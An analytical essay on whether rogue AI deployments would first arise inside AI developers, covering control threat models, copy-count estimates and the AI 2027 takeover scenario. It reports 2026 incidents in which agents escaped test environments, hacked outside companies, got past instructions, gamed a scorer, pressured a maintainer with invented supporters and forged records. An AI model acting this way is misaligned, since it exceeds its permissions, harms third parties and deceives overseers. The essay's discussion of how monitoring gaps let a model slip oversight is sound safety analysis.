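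A deployment that the model starts itself is clearly a case of rogue AI. A model that obeys a criminal employee is still under somebody's control, even if not the company's. However, nobody is properly monitoring the employee's deployment, so a misaligned model could go rogue more easily there.

Shlegeris worries about rogue deployments mainly because starting one is easy and causing a catastrophe is hard. Suppose a harmful plan takes 500 suspicious actions, and monitoring has an independent 1% chance of catching each. The plan would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected. But if one unauthorised step could free the model from monitoring, the model would have a 99% chance of taking that step undetected and could then do the rest unobserved.

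In reality the chances of being caught would not be independent. One reader of the essay pointed out that a model might find a way to avoid notice that works repeatedly, in which case 500 actions would be little riskier than one. Preventing rogue deployments would then give much less protection than the example suggests.

Shlegeris suspected that rogue internal deployments might be a bigger problem than external ones, mostly because he was optimistic about keeping the weights from leaving the data centre. A developer can limit how much data leaves, but an internal deployment doesn't need to send the weights anywhere. A rogue internal deployment would be easier to shut down, since the developer knows where the machines are, but perhaps much harder to prevent. In a later comment, he still thought the point was important, and said that anyone trying to reduce the risk from possibly misaligned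 agents inside a company should probably think more about internal deployments than about escape.

If he is right, the usual security failure will be a developer losing control of some copies of its model inside the company. For a rogue AI to start outside, the weights would have to leave the company first.

### How many copies could run

A rogue deployment inside a developer could also be very large. Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, because there would be so many of them. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computing power to run a huge number of copies.

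Karnofsky assumed that training takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or it could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he put at about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips.

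The numbers come from a report by Ajeya Cotra on the compute that transformative AI might require. Karnofsky assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036 and could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer. He set the compute used for training at ten times Cotra's central estimate of what would be available that year, and the compute needed to run the AI at a tenth of her central estimate. He also assumed, for the sake of argument, that the AIs would all co-operate against humanity. On that assumption, he thought a balance of power between companies would offer little protection, because the outcome would depend on the total resources of AIs compared with those of humans. Barak's more hopeful conclusion depends on most AIs doing what their operators want.

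Today's training runs are much smaller than 10³⁰ operations. If each copy needed as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would be enough to run only about 400,000 copies for a year. But current models seem to need less than he assumed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that GPT-5 needs between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens per second, the speed in Wijk's example, that is between a twentieth and a third of Karnofsky's figure.

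Epoch also used OpenAI's actual chips to estimate how many human workers its models could match. In October 2025, it put the hardware OpenAI used to run models at about 480,000 H100-equivalents. From this and ChatGPT's message counts, it estimated that GPT-5 could produce about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute would produce about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match the thinking of about 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two approaches to get an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

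If OpenAI had used its whole fleet this way at the end of 2025, the same calculation would give about 25 million workers. Those workers are assumed to work eight-hour days, while Karnofsky's copies run nonstop, so it is fairer to compare about 8 million copies with his 300 million. Epoch stresses that GPT-5 could not fully substitute for a person, and the estimate covers only tasks the model could do.

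*Counting AGIs* collects several similar calculations. In one, the researcher Tom Davidson divided the compute used to train GPT-4 by the length of the training run, which gave about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That would be enough to generate 3 million tokens a second, or to run 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the equivalent number to reach millions by about 2027, with each copy working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

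More recent hardware figures fit Amodei's range. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A developer with a tenth of that hardware could run between 3 and 17 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run agents is also growing faster than raw computing power, by 4.6 times in a year compared with 2.6 times.

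A company trying to improve its AI needs chips for experiments as well as for running copies of the AI. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* questions the common assumption that a developer will train an AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on the same machines. A rogue that wanted to look obedient would have to leave the experiments running, but it might not need much of the cluster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies, at 50 times human speed, on 6% of its compute.

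A million copies would not necessarily do a million times as much as one. Epoch AI notes that millions of virtual researchers might still make slow progress if nobody could divide up their work and recombine it efficiently. But a takeover may require far fewer than a million copies, and copies inside a developer would not have to earn money to rent computing power, as Segerie's would.

### *AI 2027* as an illustration

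*AI 2027* puts these ideas into a story, which is not evidence that any of it will happen. Its writers present it as one of many possible futures and say their uncertainty increases substantially after 2026.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute by August 2027. A month later it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in its data centres, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because as long as it seems obedient, the company will trust it with more work, including the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to itself. An older model, Agent-3, finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. With China's leading developer only two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government employees votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

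Agent-5 then wins the trust of executives and officials by being extremely useful. By mid-2028 it has almost complete control of OpenBrain's compute. It strikes a secret bargain with the leading Chinese AI, which is also misaligned, and the system they design together kills nearly everyone in 2030. In another ending, OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

In the story, Chinese spies also steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. The theft's main effects are to speed up Chinese research and make the Americans less willing to pause, and the stolen copy does not cause the catastrophe.

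OpenBrain is more dominant than any real developer was at the end of 2025. OpenAI was then using about 9% of the AI compute that chipmakers had sold, or 11% to 15% of the compute in operation. A share of 20% isn't far-fetched, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. OpenBrain's lead over its American rivals looks less realistic. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same team, two competitors are only a month behind. Close rivals could help contain a rogue model, but they also make it harder for a company to stop using a model it only suspects has gone rogue.

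### Harm without a rogue deployment

For most of the story, Agent-4 doesn't need a rogue deployment. Its copies run with the company's permission, on chips the company has assigned them, under monitoring that turns out to be inadequate. A search for only unauthorised copies would miss it.

Shlegeris accepts that a catastrophe could happen this way. A model that helped with intelligence analysis might introduce carefully chosen errors that led a government into a foolish war. A model doing safety research might sabotage it, so that its developer wrongly trusted a later system. But he suspects that most such catastrophes would take many actions, giving the developer many chances to notice.

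A commenter on the essay objected that this fails for models that misuse the privileges of their jobs. An agent that helps train the next generation of models could tamper with them and leave them to do the difficult work, without ever having to attack anyone directly or run without permission. Tampering might be hard as well, but the commenter saw no general reason why it had to be.

The objection weakens the claim that preventing rogue deployments would be enough to keep developers safe. The case for an inside origin remains at least as strong, and probably becomes stronger, because few outsiders have the access needed to sabotage a developer's research or its next model. The main exception is harm that requires a large public. Another of Shlegeris's examples is a companion chatbot that slowly shifts its users' opinions. It would do its damage after release, although a closed model would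 still run on the machines of its developer or a large cloud company.

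## Where the most capable models run first

The chance that a rogue AI starts inside a leading developer depends partly on how long the developer has a new model to itself and how many copies it runs in that time. After that, the model or a similar one reaches far more users.

### How far ahead the internal models are

The most precise public figures are for Anthropic. An appendix to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lists four models that the company had trained but not released. One dates from 2022, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic had therefore had Model 2 for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November. The dates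 don't show how much Anthropic used it, or whether the company meant to release it.

Model 4 scored 178.6 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5, so Model 4 led the better of the two by about 4 points. That lead is hard to convert into months. On Epoch's own index, OpenAI gained about 8 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or one point a month. But Epoch AI found that an 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models corresponded to four months, or two points a month. If Anthropic's scale is similar to Epoch's, Model 4 was two to four months ahead.

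People inside the companies describe a larger gap. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. These sources may be unusually worried, but an average of benchmarks could also miss a lot. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question in mathematics. Neither result would raise a model's average benchmark score much.

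A lead of the same number of months may also represent more progress than it used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a three-month internal lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did in 2024. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks and falling to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models. Someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

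OpenAI's researchers, for example, were running Astra while the company was still finding out what the model could do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows Astra-class training experiments under way by 20 July. OpenAI intended most of Astra's use between then and 6 August to test new safety and security measures. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra to higher-security research environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in OpenAI's safety framework. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in the experiments OpenAI analysed.

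Both companies could soon choose to make the lead much longer. Mills reports that their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep a dangerous model away from the public, but everything the model did would happen inside the developer. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills.

### How heavily developers use them

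In mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI defines a workday as eight hours, so this is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for every researcher at work. Until June, the agents had run for less total time than the researchers worked.

The median researcher was then using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that a jump in spending in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. By OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, in November, the median had reached $2,400 a day, a fourfold rise in about three months. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models rather than more copies.

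In October the agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A rogue internal deployment would probably depend on inference code, and an agent that usually fails at complex work on this code would have trouble tampering with it unnoticed. But an agent that can try many times might not need a high success rate.

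Over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July still needed at least one human intervention. This is probably more supervision than most open-weight models get on rented servers, which is a point in the developers' favour. But it will become harder to maintain if each researcher runs dozens of agents.

Anthropic may rely on its models even more. Its staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated that AI would have to speed up researchers about ten times to double the overall rate of progress. Progress depends on both better methods and more training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments is fixed, output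 is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Such self-reports are weak evidence, and Cotra calls the calculation very uncertain. But even a much smaller speed-up would give a developer a strong reason to start using each new model immediately.

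### What outsiders can see

Some AI developers now give outsiders limited access to their internal systems. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reviewing data on released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. It did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system that monitors internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR.

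A company's public account can also be more confident than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic said the overall factor was plausibly above two.

These reviews are slow compared with the pace of model development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date, and by then Anthropic had trained Models 3 and 4. If internal leads last two to four months, outsiders may learn how risky a model was only after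 its period of internal-only use has ended.

### When open-weight models catch up

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers usually find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model, then count the time between the two releases. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both of those came out in November 2025, so Kimi was about five months behind. A single comparison like this is unreliable, since Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi runs from 148 to 159.

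| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability, average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

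The June figure comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used a different index. The August figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (Semafor, 2026), and the latest from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). The longer lags are all in cyber capability, so they don't show that open-weight models have fallen further behind in general.

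A new capability might run only at its developer for two to four months (the internal lead), then on the machines of the developer and a few cloud companies for another four to seven (the lag). That adds up to roughly six to eleven months on the machines of large compute holders, which fits the argument for an inside origin fairly well if "inside" includes the cloud companies.

The exclusive period ends, though. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave only trusted defenders access. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had strong abilities of the same kind. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past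 its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but a US government testing centre also studied GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Months against numbers

The most capable models run first inside the largest compute holders, but many more copies later run outside them. Suppose *n* copies of a model run for *t* months, and each has a small chance *r* of going rogue in a given month. The expected number of rogues is about *n* × *t* × *r*, and if the copies are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − *e*^(−*ntr*).

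Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer has 2,000 researchers, each with one agent running around the clock, as at OpenAI in August. Three months of internal use makes 6,000 instance-months (one instance-month is one copy running for one month). After release, a million copies run for a year, which makes 12 million instance-months. Assume that one rogue arises per million instance-months, both before and after release.

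The expected number of rogues is then 0.006 before release and 12 afterwards, so the first would almost certainly come after release. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Chance that the first rogue arises before release | Chance that it arises in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Internal use lasts a year | 2.4% | 97.6% |
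| Rate is 100 times higher before release | 45% | 55% |
| Developer runs a million copies before release | 95% | 5% |
| Rate is 1,000 times higher everywhere | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A longer internal period makes little difference by itself. The number of internal copies matters much more, and it is growing quickly. If it rose fourfold every three months, as OpenAI's median spending did, it would go from 2,000 to a million in a little over a year. That pace may well not continue, but large developers already have enough chips to run far more than a million copies.

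The last row of the table may be the most important. A common fault will show up among the first few thousand copies, however many users come later, while a very rare one will probably show up only after wide release. Where a rogue AI would first appear therefore depends on the kind of misbehaviour. Cheating to finish a task seems fairly common, so a rogue deployment that grew out of it would probably happen inside first. Hidden hostile aims might be common too, but if they arise only in odd circumstances, wide outside use gives them many more chances to appear.

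The rate may be higher inside, because internal agents have more access, harder tasks and more compute within reach. Better monitoring and frequent human intervention tend to lower it. A hundredfold difference isn't absurd, but nobody has measured it well.

The illustration also makes released models seem more separate from the large compute holders than they are. Customers' copies of a closed model still run on those holders' machines, so the developer or cloud company could switch them off. A rogue copy would start on one of the world's largest stocks of chips, but with only a customer's access. Only copies of open-weight or stolen models can run fully outside the large compute holders.

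### Misalignment that develops in use

The formula assumes that each copy goes wrong independently and at a constant rate. Both assumptions fail if a model picks up bad aims while working and passes them on, as in Redwood Research's essay on misalignment that spreads during deployment.

A model might behave well in every test and develop dangerous ambitions only when somebody gives it an unusually ambitious task in the real world. This would probably take less ability than scheming from the start of deployment, which requires a model to hide its aims through most of its training and testing.

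One copy's ambitions could spread to others through a shared codebase, memory files or text on the internet. A copy with a long-term goal would have a reason to spread it, because more copies could then work towards it, and that copy might interfere with the instructions or servers that other copies depend on. The essay cites a milder, real case in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, often called itself "MechaHitler" on X for a period. The essay treats this as a stray character trait that spread during deployment.

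How far such aims spread depends on how many other copies each affected copy influences. If the average is 0.9, one case leads to about ten in total before the spread dies out. If the average is above one, the number of cases keeps growing until somebody intervenes or no copies are left to reach.

Millions of users give a model many more strange tasks than a few thousand researchers do, so the first copy to go wrong is more likely to be working for a customer. But misalignment would probably spread faster inside a developer, where agents work on the same code and may share memory, than among customers' copies, most of which have little contact with each other. The essay also suggests that a model may consider an ambitious plan only when it has the means, such as spare compute or a realistic chance of launching a rogue internal deployment, and those are easier to find at a developer. The first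 large group of misaligned copies is therefore not clearly more likely to arise outside a developer.

Redwood's essay describes this as quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. It expects those limits to fade, and the risk to grow as companies give agents lasting memory and let them keep learning on the job. Of the company reports the essay examines, only Anthropic's report on Mythos discussed the danger explicitly. Anthropic relied mainly on the model's weakness at careful, secret planning. The essay largely accepts this reasoning for Mythos but says it is unlikely to hold for much longer.

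Anthropic could also argue that earlier models had caused no such trouble in similar use. The author considered this reasonable only if the earlier deployments were representative, which is doubtful when each new model is more capable. In the illustration, even if 2,000 copies ran for three months without a single case, the developer could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in 2,000 instance-months. At that rate, a million copies would produce about 500 cases a month.

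## Where the recorded cases of 2026 began

The rate at which copies go wrong was a guess in that illustration, but there were some real cases in 2026. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers without permission, mostly during tests of the models' hacking ability.

An AI agent's model may run on one company's chips while the commands it issues run on another company's computers. When an outside organisation tests a closed model, the chips presumably still belong to the developer or a cloud company, since developers guard the weights closely. The "machines" below are the computers that carried out the agents' commands, because that is where an agent would first escape.

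### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The largest case began in May, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI meant many of the agents in these training runs to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file left a note on a shared internal service asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent had reached the internet without permission.

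OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI later found that the leaders responsible for the response had not known that the board existed or why it mattered.

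The agents had a new message board by the next day. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve hidden text, called a flag. The agents ran without some of the safeguards that customers' models have, so that the results would show what the models could do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents found the message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

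The agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face by combining unknown software flaws with passwords that people had left exposed online. They reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack.

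About 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that only a few OpenAI staff used. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale that was already available to the public. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The message board let its agents combine work and computing power from runs that OpenAI intended to keep separate. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

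The main part of the attack seems to have ended by accident. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing an approaching budget limit. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

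Meanwhile, agents were still working their way into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, 68 days after the first note and 11 days after the agents regained internet access, a security alert about unusual activity started a serious investigation. OpenAI's timeline puts the alert at 12:03 and the first steps to stop the tests at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. In a separate run that day, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access to the shared service with the help of material that earlier agents had left behind.

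On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed this the next day. By 23 July it had locked down the weights of the model family involved, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed because that version got little traffic. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

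This case supports the inside view on both origin and location. OpenAI made the models, and the agents started from its research environment, although they did much of the harm to another company. The case also weakens the hopeful argument's premise that leading developers watch their own machines, because OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents but not of the agents in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

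### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the test's creators think 30% to 40% may be impossible to solve in the intended way. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. They had also read the ExploitGym research paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. They were interested in Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, with clues about how the scorer worked.

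The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks. OpenAI notes that the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think learning to trick the scorer mattered more than stealing answers. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI also traced this behavior to training. Attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems became more common during one of the runs that produced the main model, and some earned rewards. That fits the explanation for reward hacking that Wiblin gave after METR's earlier assessment.

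For the independent inquiry, Wijk and Cotra, both from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, though most transcripts were missing small parts. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they describe.

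The investigation was much narrower than the incident because the investigators looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. They therefore did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's failure to respond earlier. They could not run the main model themselves. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances, which is probably the question that matters most for rogue AI.

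The three researchers also had far too much material to read themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of the agents' actions. The forgeries they found were obvious, small tests of the technique, but more careful ones would have been harder to spot. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

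### A long-running model inside OpenAI

OpenAI had run into similar trouble during more ordinary research with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model's attempt at a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The challenge's own instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public website for code, so the model spent an hour getting past its restrictions and posted them there. On another problem, it tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted.

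OpenAI noticed these problems during limited, monitored use, but does not say how quickly. It paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions and can interrupt the model. By the time OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without any serious attempt to get round the safeguards. On the same day, OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

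The harm was trivial, and several other entrants used the results the model had posted. But this case may be more informative about internal use than the hacking tests, because the model was doing research for its developer, nobody had told it to attack anything, and some monitoring was in place. Earlier models had given up when they met the same kind of restriction. OpenAI caught the behaviour and could stop it while few people had access, which also supports the more hopeful view.

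### Cases on a testing company's machines

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all had trouble in test environments belonging to the same cybersecurity company, Irregular. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag. In these cases, faulty settings had left the supposedly isolated machines connected to the internet.

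On 23 July, Anthropic began looking through its old tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. In a day it found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest of the three dated from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious.

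Anthropic had told the models in all four cases that they were in a simulation without internet access. They reacted differently when the evidence suggested otherwise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. It then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
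- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

The victims would probably not have told Anthropic about these incidents. When the company contacted the organisations affected by the first three, the two it could reach at first had not noticed them.

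In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but it changed its mind after a longer investigation. When it reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran that part of the exercise. Anthropic now describes the problem as reckless pursuit of the task, combined with a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the model to continue.

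Much less is public about the other developers' cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the case involving Meta's Muse Spark model to a configuration error. Fortune reported that Meta had promised a full account after its investigation. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target.

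Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. In each case it stopped after working out that the company was real, according to Willison's log of such incidents. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google knew about the break-ins by July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google said it had not thought them worth disclosing because Gemini had stopped and done no harm.

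These cases were inside a leading developer only in the sense that the developer made the models and probably supplied the chips that ran them. The agents' commands ran on another company's computers. Anthropic says its tests had no access to its sensitive internal systems. A model that got loose there would have been much further from its developer's code, weights and spare chips than the agents inside OpenAI were.

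### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a worse problem on its own machines. In this case, AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, to measure what the models could do with the same access as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models to solve two versions of a hacking challenge. In 10 of those attempts, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

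Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did in one of 35 (3%). The samples are small, and most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, so the difference between the models could easily be smaller or larger than it looks.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It pressured a human maintainer to accept the change and invented people who supported it. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, which later agents found and used.

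On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. But it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, and it noted that in several cases only an alert person kept the agents from succeeding.

The agents were trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led them to believe they could not solve it within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the mistake does not fully explain their behavior.

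### Cases that outsiders found

Developers and testers found most of the cases so far through their own investigations. Independent researchers found several others that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described how agents in training at OpenAI had exchanged thousands of messages on public wikis over several weeks to try to do better on web research tasks. Three of them then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May.

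The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after these reports and found edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents. Willison dates the earliest edits to 12 May, nearly five months before the foundation's announcement in October. He guesses that they came from a group of agents similar to the one on the other wikis, or perhaps the same one. Later that week, *The New York Times* reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them.

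The table gives the main cases. Delays run from the first known misbehaviour to the point at which somebody recognised it.

| Case | Maker of the model | Machines the agents worked on | What they sought | Who noticed, and after how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | OpenAI's, then Hugging Face's and others | A way to fool a test's scorer | Hugging Face within days; OpenAI 11 days after agents regained internet access |
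| Long-running model | OpenAI | OpenAI's | Success on research tasks | OpenAI; delay not public |
| Four Claude incidents | Anthropic | Irregular's | A hidden flag | Anthropic, up to about seven months |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Irregular's | Success on a hacking test | Not public |
| Gemini | Google | Irregular's | A hidden flag | Google knew within about two months |
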